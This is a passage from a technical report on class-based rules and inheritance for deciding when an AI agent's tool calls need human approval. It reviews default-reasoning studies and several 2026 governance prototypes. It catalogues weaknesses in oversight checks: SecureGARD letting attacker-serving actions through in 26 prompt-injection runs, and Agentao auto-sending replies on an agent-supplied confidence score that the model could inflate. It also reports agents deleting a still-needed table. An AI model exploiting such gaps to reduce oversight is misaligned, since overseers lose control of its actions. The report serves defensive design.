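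Doyle and Patil (1991), in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, attribute to Levesque and Brachman an argument about how to give timely and correct answers in the most critical applications. The early systems NIKL, LOOM and BACK instead kept richer languages and used procedures that could miss some class memberships even when they finished. A missed membership may be only a nuisance in a program that helps people organise information, but in an oversight system the missed superclass could be the one that requires approval, and the output wouldn't show that it was missing. A smaller language whose classifier always finishes is therefore the better choice for oversight, with ordinary code handling the conditions it can't express.

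## How people and language models reason with defaults and exceptions

A logic engine applies a taxonomy consistently, but the people who write and read the taxonomy may not expect the engine's answers. The principle that a subclass overrides its parent class comes mostly from researchers' intuitions about penguins and elephants. So does the view that nothing follows from the Nixon diamond. In 1989 the computer scientist Vladimir Lifschitz published 25 benchmark problems in default reasoning, with the answers that researchers generally accepted. Elio and Pelletier (1993), in *Human Benchmarks on AI's Benchmark Problems*, objected that nobody had checked whether ordinary people give those answers. Language models need a similar check, because an organisation could put its taxonomy in a prompt and have a model work out the levels instead of a logic engine.

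### Whether people let the subclass win

People readily follow a chain of defaults when nothing conflicts with it. *On Using Human Nonmonotonic Reasoning to Inform Artificial Systems* (Ford, 2005) describes experiments in which Ford and Billington gave university students problems about invented plants and animals, so nobody could answer from memory. In one problem, all zillos are small, small plants are usually found in deserts, and Garffi is a zillo. All 19 students concluded that Garffi is probably found in a desert.

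They did much worse when a subclass contradicted its superclass.

| Problem | Who answered | Share giving the researchers' answer |
|---|---|---|
| A chain with no conflict | 19 students | 19 of 19 |
| A chain of two defaults with no conflict | 19 students | 17 of 19 |
| Penguin pattern, invented species | 19 students | 7 of 19 |
| Penguin pattern, second study | 12 students | 2 of 12 |
| A longer conflict that specificity settles | 19 students | 6 of 19 |
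| Subclass with an override, natural kinds | 64 people | 69% to 72% |
| Subclass with an override, human-made kinds | 64 people | 55% to 58% |
| Nixon diamond | Pilot study | About half |

The penguin example follows the same pattern as DeleteTemporaryFiles, which overrides the level it would inherit from DeleteData. Hewson and Vogel (1994), in *Psychological Evidence for Assumptions of Path-Based Inheritance Reasoning*, tested several assumptions behind inheritance networks and found that people treated the subclass's value as one more piece of evidence rather than as an override, which left the answer undecided. Ford adds that most participants in that study were reluctant to draw any conclusion. The results supported the theory better on redundancy, since people recognised certain links as redundant.

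The two rows with 64 people come from *On Reasoning with Default Rules and Exceptions* (Elio and Pelletier, 1996). Participants read short texts styled as newspaper articles. In one, most conifers have bitter sap, but most species in a subclass called Pinaceae have sweet sap. Participants then judged the sap of a Pinaceae tree that the article hadn't mentioned, and about 70% gave the subclass's value. The result was probably better partly because the article introduces the subclass with "however", so readers can see that it is meant as an exception. A taxonomy can mark an exception in the same way by displaying "level 0, replacing level 2 from DeleteData" instead of just "level 0".

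Agreement was lower for human-made kinds, such as medieval instruments and cigarettes under different tax laws. It fell further, from 69% to 41–47%, when the article also mentioned how many members the classes had. Elio and Pelletier suggest that people expect human-made classes to vary more, and that mentioning class sizes draws attention to this. Software tools are human-made, so the lower figures probably better indicate how engineers would read a taxonomy of agent actions.

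Elio and Pelletier describe a pilot study of the Nixon diamond but don't give the number of participants. About half drew no conclusion, and the rest split evenly between calling Republican Quakers pacifists and calling them hawks. If reviewers split the same way over a purge that is both deletion and maintenance, two picked at random would give the same answer about three times in eight and opposite answers about one time in eight. However, when the participants read that both pacifists and hawks are normally politically active, they accepted the floating conclusion that Republican Quakers are too.

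Adding an exception to one branch of a taxonomy may change how people read another branch, though probably by less than the pilot suggested. In the pilot, nearly 90% of people concluded that birds other than ostriches fly when birds were the only exception to "animals normally don't fly", but only 53% did when the problem also mentioned bats. In the 1996 study, the same addition lowered agreement by only three percentage points. A large effect would be awkward for anyone who maintains a taxonomy, because adding an exception for duplicate files could make colleagues doubt the one for temporary files.

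### What people do instead

Ford lists the strategies that led people to other answers. Some counted the paths for and against, including paths that didn't exist. Others judged by path length, trusted whichever argument contained "all", or favored the larger class. Some forgot a line of the problem. The preference for "all" is a particular risk in a taxonomy, because most of its "is a kind of" links are strict. A reader with this habit would think that clearing a cache needs approval, since *all* cache-clearing calls are deletions, and would be puzzled when the system ran one without it.

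The people who did well compared how much each argument guarantees. "All deletions of temporary files are deletions, and deletions usually need approval" could be true even if no deletion of temporary files needed approval, because other deletions could be the majority. "Deletions of temporary files usually don't need approval" is directly about these deletions, so it is the stronger argument. Ford tested this skill with questions about whose friends are whose. Of 17 undergraduates, 4 answered both key questions correctly, compared with 7 of 10 postgraduates and academics.

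This method often gives the same answer as specificity, but for different reasons, and sometimes the answers differ. Suppose a taxonomy contains three statements: clean-up jobs usually delete customer records, every deletion of customer records needs approval, and clean-up jobs usually don't need approval. Specificity favours the last statement because it is about the narrower class. But the first two imply that clean-up jobs usually *do* need approval, so the taxonomy contradicts itself. People who passed Ford's test tended to answer "can't tell" to such problems. That answer is better for oversight because the taxonomy contains a mistake that someone needs to find. In *Human nonmonotonic reasoning*, Ford (2005) also found problems where specificity gave no answer but people could still reach a rational one by comparing the strength of the arguments.

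People also use information that inheritance networks do not. In Elio and Pelletier's 1996 study, 69 people read that medical journals are usually in the health sciences library, but that *Cardiac News* is kept elsewhere. They then had to say where a second medical journal was. According to Lifschitz's benchmark answers, the exception for one journal does not affect the conclusion about the other.

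| What the two journals had in common | Applied the default | Expected another exception | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing mentioned | 70% | 12% | 7% |
| Superficial features, such as a blue cover | 54% | 18% | 3% |
| Features that could explain the exception, such as frequent theft | 45% | 19% | 21% |

The remaining participants gave some other answer. The percentages combine this problem with three others of the same design.

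People seem right to be cautious in the last row. If one cache-clearing tool wipes a folder because of a bug in a shared library, there is reason to suspect a second tool that uses the library, even though a taxonomy would still give the second tool level 0. Someone should record the use of that library as an attribute so that the engine can use it. People's answers in the middle row are harder to defend, since a journal's blue cover is weak evidence of where a library keeps it. Elio and Pelletier concede that some of the features they had classed as superficial may have been relevant.

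Elio and Pelletier argue that a theory of default reasoning should match what ordinary people conclude. Ford rejects this, because an answer that someone reaches by counting imaginary paths can't serve as a standard. Neither view quite fits oversight, where the right level for a call depends on the harm it could do. A rule that most people disagree with isn't necessarily unsafe, but it is easy to misuse. For example, a product team may record an override expecting a reviewer to treat the conflict as open, while the engine treats it as settled. The simplest precaution is for the program to list a few affected calls with their old and new levels whenever somebody edits the taxonomy, and ask that person to confirm them, so that nobody has to work out inheritance in their head.

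### Language models on invented taxonomies

In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) built a program that generates conversations in which a model has to apply defaults and then revise its conclusions. A conversation starts with some general rules and a question. Each later turn adds one fact and asks the question again, and the model answers yes, no or unknown. For example, a model might learn that one invented class normally has a property and that a second class is a subclass of the first. Asked whether the second class has the property, it should answer yes. If the next turn makes the second class an exception, the answer should change to no.

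The names are meaningless words such as "Kitylu", so a model can't answer from what it knows about penguins. The test set has 18,390 questions in 900 conversations, with 300 conversations of each of three types:

- **Default reasoning** uses chains of default rules, with exceptions, irrelevant facts, and sources that contradict one another and differ in priority.
- **Linear inheritance** uses a single chain of classes, in which an exception can stop a property from passing down.
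- **Tree inheritance** adds sibling classes, whose exceptions should make no difference to the class in question.

Sadhu and colleagues tested nine models. They tested one of them both with and without extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it answers. The table covers seven of the nine models, all without extended thinking. The inheritance columns average the results for chains and trees.

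| Model | Default reasoning, easy | Default reasoning, hard | Inheritance, easy | Inheritance, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 87% | 79% | 95% | 78% |
| Gemma-4-MoE | 79% | 75% | 91% | 65% |
| GPT-5.1 | 64% | 55% | 95% | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79% | 65% | 91% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 51% | 31% | 80% | 45% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 54% | 61% | 57% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 39% | 64% | 42% |

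Random guessing among three answers would score about 33%. Models that reasoned before answering clearly did better than the rest. GPT-5.1 dates from 2025 and most of the others are small enough to run on modest hardware, so leading models in late 2026 would probably score much higher.

Even so, a high score would be a weak argument for replacing the engine. A short program based on the inheritance theory of Horty, Thomason and Touretzky produced the answer key, so a logic engine built on the same theory would answer every question correctly. The inheritance problems are also easier than a real taxonomy in one way, because each class has only one parent and a conflict like the one between deletion and maintenance in the nightly purge cannot occur.

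### Failing to withdraw a conclusion

More worryingly, some models often failed to change their answers when new facts defeated them. Sadhu and colleagues looked at turns where a model had just answered yes, and compared its accuracy when the new fact supported that answer with its accuracy when the new fact defeated it. On default reasoning, GPT-5.1 was 94 percentage points less accurate when the fact defeated its answer, which it correctly changed only 3.5% of the time. The gap was 67 points for both GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-32B, but only 8 for Gemma-4-12B. On inheritance, GPT-5.1's gap fell to 25 points and GPT-5-mini's nearly disappeared.

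Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but a simpler habit, preferring the word "yes", could explain part of it. A model that always repeated "yes" would be right whenever the new fact supported its answer and wrong whenever it didn't, a gap of 100 points in accuracy. Their comparison can't separate this preference from attachment to an earlier answer, because it includes no turns on which a model has answered "no" and should switch to "yes".

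Both explanations support wording the oversight question so that "yes" means approval is needed. Suppose a model's earlier answer allowed a call to delete scratch files to run without approval, and a later message adds that a running job still needs the files. If the question was "May this run without approval?", a model that keeps answering yes will allow the deletion. Repeating yes to "Does this need approval?" would only take a few seconds of a reviewer's time. Starting a new conversation for each decision, with every known fact in the prompt, should also help, because there is then no earlier answer for the model to repeat.

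Some models labelled a fact as weakening their conclusion but kept the conclusion anyway. After each new fact in the default problems, Sadhu and colleagues also asked whether it had strengthened or weakened the case. When a fact defeated GPT-5-mini's earlier answer, the model labelled the fact as weakening 95% of the time but changed its answer correctly only 20% of the time. A system could therefore call a person whenever the model labels a new fact as weakening the case for running an action. But the label can depend on the order of the questions. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect of the fact before asking for the conclusion, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy on weakening facts fell from 97% to 26%.

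Extended thinking reduced Qwen3-32B's gap on default reasoning from 67 points to about 1. But GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering and still had a gap of 67 points, so thinking doesn't reliably close the gap.

Models also differed in how often a fact about another branch led them to wrongly change their answer. Llama-3.1-8B did so after 36% of such facts, while GPT-5.1 and Gemma-4-31B did so after fewer than 1%. Distance within a branch was a bigger problem. For most models, confidence in the correct answer fell as the number of links between the new fact and the question grew, which would make a deep taxonomy harder to apply than a shallow one.

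### Letting a model write the rules and an engine run them

Another option is to use the model as a translator. Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LOGicalThought*, built a system that takes a long document of rules, a scenario and a statement, and decides whether the statement follows, contradicts the rules or is left open. It works in five steps:

1. A language model selects the rules that seem relevant.
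2. It turns them into a graph of concepts and relations, together with the facts of the scenario.
3. It translates the graph into a program of facts, rules and overriding rules for ErgoAI, a logic engine that supports exceptions.
4. A script corrects simple syntax errors, the system discards whatever still fails to compile, and the engine runs the rest.
5. The model reads the graph, the remaining program and any answers from the engine, and gives the verdict.

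Nananukul and colleagues tested the method on contracts, US tax law, clinical trial reports and the rulebook of *Dungeons & Dragons*. It improved overall performance by 11.84% across the models they tried. Its gain over the strongest alternative was up to 13.2% on conditional statements and up to 10.2% on negated ones, but only up to 5.5% on statements with exceptions, which matter most here.

The design would need changes before it could decide oversight. If the rule "deletions of data need approval" fails to compile, the program loses that rule but keeps its exception for temporary files. The model may still find the missing rule in the graph, but this isn't guaranteed. The model also gives the final verdict, so it can override a correct answer from the engine.

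An organisation can avoid both problems because its taxonomy changes far less often than the queries against it. A model can translate the written policy into a program once, a person can check the translation, and the system can reject any program that doesn't compile in full. After that, the system can use the engine's answers without consulting the model again.

### Invented words, real policies and oversight decisions

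These experiments differ so much in design that their scores aren't comparable.

| Experiment | Material | Form of the task | Source of the right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elio and Pelletier | Everyday stories and short articles | Single questions | Lifschitz's benchmarks |
| Ford | Invented species, friends, everyday items | Single questions, some with interviews | Specificity, or the logical strength of the arguments |
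| Sadhu and colleagues | Meaningless words | Long conversations | A program |
| Nananukul and colleagues | Contracts, statutes, trial reports, game rules | Single questions | Existing labels, adapted with templates |

Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on 20 patterns of default reasoning, also using familiar material such as "birds fly" and "ravens are black". Several leading models handled many of the problems well, but results varied widely between models and prompt styles.

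Tests that use familiar words are easier for a model, but they don't show how it reached its answers. Nananukul and colleagues found that newer models already scored 90% to 95% on existing tests of this type with a basic prompt, and they suspected that some of the material had been in the training data. Meaningless words stop a model from answering from memory, but they also remove a problem that an oversight system would face, because a model has strong expectations about words like "cache" and "temporary". If an organisation sets level 2 for deleting temporary files from a shared server, a model may instead answer from its general belief that such files are disposable, and a test with meaningless words like "Kitylus" wouldn't reveal that.

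No person or model in these experiments had to decide whether an action should run. The scoring treats a wrong "yes" the same as a wrong "no", so a model with 95% accuracy could still err only toward too little oversight. The tasks also supply the classes, whereas a model overseeing an agent would first have to classify the agent's call, and models sometimes rate dangerous calls as safe at that step. The experiments also didn't ask people or models to judge whether a written policy should have an exception it lacks, such as letting an agent delete a leaked password before anyone can approve the deletion.

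An organisation could measure some of this on its own taxonomy by running a few hundred past calls through the engine and asking a model to assign each a level from the same written rules. It could then count separately the calls where the model's level is lower and those where it is higher. A disagreement may reveal a mistake in the model's answer or in the taxonomy. For example, the engine gives DeleteScratchFiles level 0 because nobody recorded a reason for a higher level, but a model might assign a higher one based on what scratch files are used for.

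## Prototype systems that govern agents by class of action

Between May and November 2026, researchers published four systems that check an agent's tool calls against rules about classes of action, without relying on the agent's own model for the verdict. Only two have published performance measurements, which cover successful attacks, completed tasks and financial losses, but not how often an action got the right oversight level.

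### AgenticRei: rules about classes of data

AgenticRei is a prototype from Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*. Its rules state what an agent may do, what it must not do, and what it must do afterwards. It handles a tool call in three steps:

1. **Extract.** Software between the agent and its tools intercepts the call and reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource, such as "this agent, read, that record".
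2. **Evaluate.** A reasoner that holds the rules and a class hierarchy looks for prohibitions and permissions that match. It answers "permit" or "prohibit", or "deny by default" if no rule permits the call.
3. **Apply.** A permitted call runs, and the agent is told of any duty that comes with the permission, such as notifying the head of security after installing software. Otherwise the call doesn't run, and the agent gets a message about the violation.

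Errors and time-outs also end in a denial, so an unfinished computation never counts as permission.

The clearest use of inheritance is a ban on reading protected health information, which applies to the whole class. The hierarchy lists treatment plans and genetic test results as kinds of health information, so the ban covers both. It would also cover any kind of record added to the class later, without a change to the policy. This hierarchy classifies only the data, whereas a class like ReadPersonalRecords combines the data with the action. The example policy contains no permissions, so the default would stop every read even without the ban. The ban matters only when another rule permits reading more generally.

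Exceptions work through named priorities. In one example, a company forbids agents to export regulated datasets but permits it for an agent with a credential from the compliance office. Both rules match such an agent, so a third named statement gives the permission priority over the prohibition. A more specific rule doesn't automatically take priority, so under the same scheme DeleteTemporaryFiles wouldn't override DeleteData until somebody wrote a statement to that effect. This is more work, but it removes any doubt about whether the author meant to make an exception.

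A priority also affects only the two rules it names. In a payments example, treasury approval lifts a ban on high-value transactions, but the agent still has to report the payment to the authorities. A second priority waives the report for certain exempt customers. Rational closure, by contrast, can drop unrelated duties such as the duty to report.

The drawback is that someone has to foresee each conflict. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their policy language has no tool for checking in advance whether rules conflict. If nobody has ranked the rule about deletion against the rule about maintenance, the gap won't show up until an agent tries to run purge_old_backups.

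On a single machine, the prototype made each decision in less than 10 milliseconds, and the reasoner's query took less than one millisecond. It works out all the subclass relationships when it loads, so each call needs only a lookup.

Joshi and colleagues present five worked examples and simulate the credential check, but they don't test accuracy. The most useful accuracy figure would be how often the extraction step gives a record the right type, because a health record with the wrong type escapes the ban even if the reasoner makes no mistakes.

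### Does Cedar need every type listed?

Joshi and colleagues compare AgenticRei with Cedar, a language for writing access rules. They are only partly right in saying that someone using Cedar to ban reading health information must write a condition for each type of record or maintain a separate list of types.

Cedar's documentation describes two operators that could express the ban. The operator "is" tests for one exact type, so a rule using it would have to list every type. But the operator "in" tests whether something lies anywhere beneath something else in a hierarchy. If an application put genetic tests under health records and health records under protected information, a single rule could forbid reading anything "in" protected information. Cedar also lets an application group actions in several tiers, and Cedar's *Grammar specification for JSON schemas* includes a "memberOf" element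 for declaring the groups. DeleteTemporaryFiles could therefore be a member of DeleteData and fall under its rules.

AgenticRei loads the hierarchy once, while a Cedar application has to send the relevant part with every request. If the application leaves out the link between genetic tests and health records, the ban doesn't match. Cedar also ignores any policy that produces an error, so a prohibition that refers to a missing attribute may not block the call, whereas AgenticRei would deny it.

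Joshi and colleagues also say that a type missing from the list is silently unprotected, but this is true only if some broad permission covers it, because Cedar denies any request that no policy permits. AgenticRei has the same weakness when nobody has placed a new type in its hierarchy.

Cedar has no named priorities. A Cedar prohibition overrides every permission, so the policy author has to write any exception into the prohibition, for example "forbid deletions unless the action is in DeleteTemporaryFiles". If a security team owned that prohibition, a product team that wanted an exception would need the security team to edit it. This is slower, but the security team finds out about the exception.

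### SecureGARD: what an action needs before it runs

*SecureGARD* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) groups calls from different tools into shared action classes, so one rule about sending email covers every tool that sends it. Four relations connect a class to states of the world. The table gives examples of how they could apply to deletions.

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requires | The state must hold before the action runs | Deleting a table requires a backup |
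| Establishes | The action makes the state true | Copying the table establishes a backup |
| Invalidates | The action makes the state false | Deleting the copy invalidates the backup |
| Observes | The action's result can show whether the state holds | Listing stored copies observes the backup |

SecureGARD first checks the call against limits that come from the user's request, the tool's capabilities and the origin of the arguments. A call that breaks these limits is "forbidden". For any other call, it collects the states that the action class requires and removes those it has already verified. The call is "waiting" if any states remain and "ready" if none do.

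Unlike a level 2 call, a waiting call doesn't wait for a person. The agent may take other steps to supply what is missing, and SecureGARD then checks the original call again. If the agent tries to delete a table that has no backup, it can make a backup and retry. The agent's assertion that a backup exists doesn't count, because SecureGARD accepts only facts it can verify from the structured results of tools.

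This design handles state-dependent risk well, as POLAR does with its conditions, but it has no exceptions. Tools inherit every requirement of their class, and a subclass can add requirements but can't remove them. If DeleteData requires a backup, so does clearing a cache. Avoiding this would mean moving that requirement to a narrower class, such as deletions of data that software can't regenerate. Because subclasses can only add requirements, multiple inheritance causes no conflicts over them. A purge that is both deletion and maintenance must meet the requirements of both.

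Xiong and colleagues tested SecureGARD on three prompt injection benchmarks. No attack succeeded, but the agents usually completed fewer ordinary tasks.

| Benchmark | Model | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, SecureGARD | Benign tasks completed, no defence | Benign tasks completed, SecureGARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 27.3% | 0% | 67.4% | 58.8% |
| ASB | GPT-4o-mini | 49.1% | 0% | 51.7% | 34.8% |
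| AgentDyn | GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 0% | 46.7% | 20.0% |
| AgentDojo | Qwen3.8-Flash | 2.8% | 0% | 87.3% | 61.4% |
| ASB | Qwen3.8-Flash | 10.5% | 0% | 23.7% | 35.3% |
| AgentDyn | Qwen3.8-Flash | 2.2% | 0% | 73.3% | 26.7% |

SecureGARD's trade-off looks worst for Qwen3.8-Flash on AgentDyn. Attacks succeeded only 2.2% of the time without a defence, and preventing them lowered benign task success by nearly 47 percentage points. Most existing defences did even worse there. On AgentDojo and AgentDyn, Qwen was the more capable model but lost more benign task success, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to use SecureGARD with a leading model of late 2026.

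Zero successes in the 477 attacked runs on AgentDojo is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.6%, and none of the benchmarks' attacks were designed to get past SecureGARD. The AgentDojo results may also overstate how well the system works, because Xiong and colleagues used 40% of that benchmark's tasks to learn rules and appear to have tested on the complete set. The ASB and AgentDyn results are better evidence because they used nothing from those benchmarks for learning.

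### What the action classes contributed

Xiong and colleagues also removed parts of SecureGARD one at a time, using GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo. Without the shared action classes, benign task success fell from 58.8% to 24.7%, by far the largest drop from any removal. The test doesn't show how much inheritance helps, because the researchers removed the shared classes without trying a flat list of them instead. Some of the drop may also have occurred because the rest of the system lacked information it was built to use.

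The classes seem to have mattered more for finishing tasks than for stopping attacks. When the researchers removed the reasoning about required states, attacks succeeded in one of 477 runs (0.21%). Removing a single rule, against changes that don't serve the user's goal, raised the rate to 1.7%, or about eight runs.

SecureGARD can also learn new rules before deployment. GPT-4o proposes them from summaries of training runs, for example that sending an email requires a verified recipient. The evidence for such a rule is that, in several independent tasks, the same action fails or waits when the required state is missing and goes ahead when it is present. Other software then checks that the new rule is consistent with the old ones and preserves a set of protected conclusions. Results on held-out tasks can be used to reject a rule but not to support it.

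This process added 24 rules. On ASB with GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate fell from 4.3% with the initial rules to 0% with the new ones, while benign task success fell from 36.5% to 34.8%. The attack success rate without any defence was 49.1%, so most of the reduction came from the initial rules, before any learning. The new rules passed all six checks that earlier behaviour hadn't changed, but six checks are few for 24 rules.

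In 421 of the 477 attacked runs, SecureGARD altered a tool's results before the agent's model read them. The agent proposed an action that served the attacker's goal in only 38 runs. SecureGARD rejected or deferred such an action in 13 runs, and such an action went ahead in 26. These two counts overlap because an agent can propose more than one such action in a run. None of the 26 runs completed an attack as the benchmark defines it.

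For oversight, the 26 runs in which the check let through at least one action it should have stopped matter more than the fact that no attack succeeded. They make up about two-thirds of the runs that contained such an action. The attacks may have failed because they needed a further step or because an argument was wrong, and an organisation can't rely on either.

### Seven classes without a hierarchy

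*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that treats each action as a small insurance risk. The system estimates a reserve, a cautious figure for what the action could cost, and lets the action run if the reserve fits within a budget. Otherwise it takes a safer step that depends on the action's class. It checks the classes in the order below and stops at the first that fits.

| Class | Test | If the reserve exceeds the budget |
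|---|---|---|
| External commitment | Binds someone outside the system's control | Passes the request to a person |
| High monetary | Moves money above a fixed cap | Drafts the action for a person to approve |
| Low monetary | Moves money up to the cap | Always runs |
| Destructive | Overwrites or removes data irreversibly | Logs the proposal |
| Modifying write | Overwrites or removes data reversibly | Shows what would change |
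| Additive write | Only adds data | Always runs |
| Read-only | Changes nothing | Always runs |

The tests place an action by its described features, based on what it does and not on its name. But the classes have no subclasses, so nothing is inherited, and every action belongs to exactly one class. A payment that also commits the company to a supplier counts as an external commitment, because Chen regards that as the hardest property to insure.

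One of Chen's stress tests shows a problem with keeping only the first match. A general database tool was called with a command to delete a table. When the system classified the call as an external commitment, the class at the top of the list, it set a reserve of 230 units, and the deletion ran within a budget of 500. When the system read the command and classified the call as destructive, it set a reserve of 1,000, and the deletion didn't run. Chen's remedy is to read the command before choosing a class, which corrects this call. But a call that is both external and destructive would still get only the first class, and so perhaps the lower reserve.

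Another test split a 500-dollar refund into ten coupons of 50 dollars. The single refund needed a reserve of 675 units, but each coupon fell in the low monetary class and needed none. Chen fixed this by adding up the amounts for each customer over a period, much as RATION keeps running totals.

Chen also let three language models work on a real database. In one task, the agent had to retire a table that looked unused but was still needed. With a budget of 500 units, the system prevented the loss in all 30 runs across two tasks. That was almost guaranteed, since deleting the table needed a reserve of about 6,359, and the fallback set by the action's class applied only when the budget was too small. With a budget of 6,500, each GPT model deleted the table in all five of its runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five.

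A separate simulation of customer refunds counted losses from refusing legitimate requests as well as from harmful actions. Average losses fell from $302 without controls to $13 with a budget of 100 units. At that budget, the system released only 20% of the agent's authority, weighted by class and amount. The simulation had five scenarios, so these figures illustrate the trade-off but can't predict it for a real company.

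### Agentao: rules in layers

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe software that sits between an agent and the application using it. It can allow a call, ask a person or deny the call, which correspond to levels 0, 2 and 3. It goes through its rules in a fixed order and stops as soon as one decides:

1. Deny the call if it is on a built-in list of unsafe actions.
2. Deny it if the agent is in read-only mode and the tool can change something.
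3. Deny it if it breaks a restriction set for this particular run.
4. Follow the first matching rule written by the user or the application.
5. Follow the first matching rule of the current mode. There are four modes: read-only, planning, changes within a project, and full access.
6. Ask a person if the tool is marked as needing confirmation. Otherwise, allow the call.

Rules can match a tool's name, its arguments and the current state, but subclasses don't inherit them. A narrow rule overrides a broad one only if it comes first. If an application lists "ask before deletions" above "allow deletions of temporary files", the exception never applies. The nightly purge gets the level of whichever rule is listed higher, as it did with the first-listed reasoner. An engineer can at least see the order by reading the list, whereas the order is harder to see in a large network of classes.

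The last step is the weakest because a tool runs if no rule mentions it and nobody marked it as needing confirmation. Many authors don't annotate their tools, so this could happen often unless the application adds the missing marks itself.

Jin and colleagues give three case studies and say they have no quantitative evaluation. In one case study, an agent answers support tickets, and the application sends a reply automatically if the call's "confidence" argument is at least 0.9. The agent's model supplies that argument, so the model can reduce oversight of the agent by reporting higher confidence.

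### What each system inherits, and the anomalies nobody tested

| System | What passes down | How to make an exception | When rules conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticRei | Rules about a class of data | A permission with a named priority | The higher-ranked rule wins |
| Cedar | Rules about groups of actions or resources | An "unless" condition in the prohibition | The prohibition wins |
| SecureGARD | Required states and effects of an action class | None | Requirements add up |
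| Chen's seven classes | Nothing | None | The first class that fits applies |
| Agentao | Nothing | An earlier rule | The first matching rule applies, after the fixed denials |

An action can also inherit risk labels from earlier events in an agent's history. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses logical rules to pass labels such as "contains a secret" from one event to every later event that depends on it. An email can then carry the label because of a file the agent read earlier, even though sending email is harmless as a class. This method suits information leaks better than a taxonomy does, but it has no subclasses whose attributes could override those of a more general class.

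None of the four prototypes was evaluated on the classical problem cases: redundant links, the Nixon diamond, doubt about one attribute that removes a restriction elsewhere, or floating conclusions. Two demonstrations come closest. AgenticRei shows an exception that leaves an unrelated duty in place, but only in a worked example about payments. Chen checked that reordering the actions in a bundle doesn't change their total reserve, but this check doesn't cover the order of classes.

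Some of these problems can't arise in systems this simple. A redundant link does no harm in AgenticRei, Cedar or SecureGARD, because they check only whether something belongs to a class and never compare paths. SecureGARD and Chen's system have no overrides, so they can't apply one wrongly. But because these systems don't use specificity to choose between rules, people have to rank the rules, order them or draw the classes more finely.

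Wherever a rule can name a whole class, an exception can still cover more actions than intended. In Cedar, "forbid deletions unless the action is in DeleteTemporaryFiles" also exempts DeleteScratchFiles once somebody adds it as a subclass, because "in" covers every level of the hierarchy. If another rule permits deletions, the agent can then delete a running job's scratch files. The same would happen in AgenticRei if a permission for the whole class outranked the ban on deletions. An easy test would be to add a subclass that its author has said nothing about and check whether its calls run.

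## Rules that make errors fall on the side of more oversight

Every method described so far sometimes assigns a wrong level, so it matters whether the errors lead to too much oversight or too little. An organisation can set rules to prompt a reviewer when facts are missing or conflicts are unresolved, though reviewers then have more prompts to read.

### Raise-only inheritance

Under raise-only inheritance, a subclass can raise the level it inherits but can't lower it. A call therefore gets the highest level recorded on any class that contains it:

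level(*x*) = max { L(*c*) : *c* contains *x* }

Here L(*c*) is the level recorded on class *c*. The classes that contain a call are those it was placed in and every class above them. Both DeleteTemporaryFiles (level 0) and DeleteData (level 2) contain clear_build_cache, so its level is now 2 and clearing a cache needs approval. The purge of old backups also gets level 2, because the 0 on MaintenanceJob can't cancel the 2 on DeleteData.

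This rule gives exactly one answer if at least one of a call's classes has a recorded level, because the links determine which classes contain the call and a finite set of levels has exactly one maximum. The answer doesn't depend on the order in which the classes were entered, and there are no competing extensions to choose between.

The answer is also quick to compute. A program follows the links upward from the call and needs to visit each class at most once, so it takes at most as many steps as there are classes and links combined. With 3,000 classes and 5,000 links, that is at most 8,000 steps.

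Finally, adding a class or link can't lower the level of a call that already has one. It can only add to the classes that contain the call. The class with the old maximum is still among them, so the new maximum is at least as high.

This solves several earlier problems. The redundant ReadData tag on export_patient_list has no effect, and DeleteScratchFiles gets level 2 from DeleteData even though nobody recorded anything for it. The rule also works for risk attributes if the program always takes the riskier value. A purge whose reversibility is disputed then counts as irreversible, so the dispute can't remove the need for approval.

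The guarantee covers only additions. If someone removes the link from DeleteTemporaryFiles to DeleteData, the levels below that link can fall. The rule also doesn't help when a class is missing. If archive_orders, the tool that compresses old orders and deletes the originals, is only in MaintenanceJob, its maximum is still 0. A call that fits no class has no levels to compare, and a programmer might mistakenly let the maximum of an empty list be 0. The program should instead send such calls to a person, who may then classify them as harmless. This is the only case where adding a class lowers the level.

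*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) presents a system that works almost this way. A language model assigns each tool to categories such as deleting or spending, and the user chooses "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category. If several rules match, the strictest applies, and a tool with no matching rule triggers a prompt. When Yan simulated a ban on each category in turn, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending low-confidence classifications to the user reduced misses to 11% and raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The remaining misses were high-confidence misclassifications, which no rule for combining levels can correct. Yan chose many ambiguous tools for this test, so error rates on ordinary tools may be lower.

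The drawback of raise-only inheritance is that every deletion now needs approval, even clearing a cache. It is safer to keep the high level on the general class, DeleteData, and allow a few tightly controlled exemptions than to give DeleteData level 0 and put level 2 on a new subclass, DeleteIrreplaceableData. The subclass design would let cache clearing run without approval, but if a tool's description left out whether anyone could regenerate the data, placement would stop at DeleteData and the deletion would run at level 0.

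### Exemptions with an owner, a condition and an end date

An exemption cancels the level of one named class for calls that meet a stated condition. An exemption for caches could read: "The level on DeleteData does not apply if software can regenerate every target and no running job is using one. The head of data security has approved this exemption until 1 March 2027." For clear_build_cache, the program drops the 2 from DeleteData and takes the maximum of the remaining levels, which is 0. If the call also read personal records, the 2 from ReadPersonalRecords would still count. The notice to the data's owner also stays in force, so exemptions don't cause the inheritance blocking seen with rational closure.

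The condition should test facts about the call rather than its class, because otherwise later subclasses such as DeleteScratchFiles would be exempt too. When a program can't complete the test, a person gets a prompt. Microsoft's training guide *Define risk-based autonomy and action boundaries* recommends full automation only when failures are reversible. It also treats any change to certain folders, such as those for infrastructure and security, as high risk by default because small edits there can have large effects.

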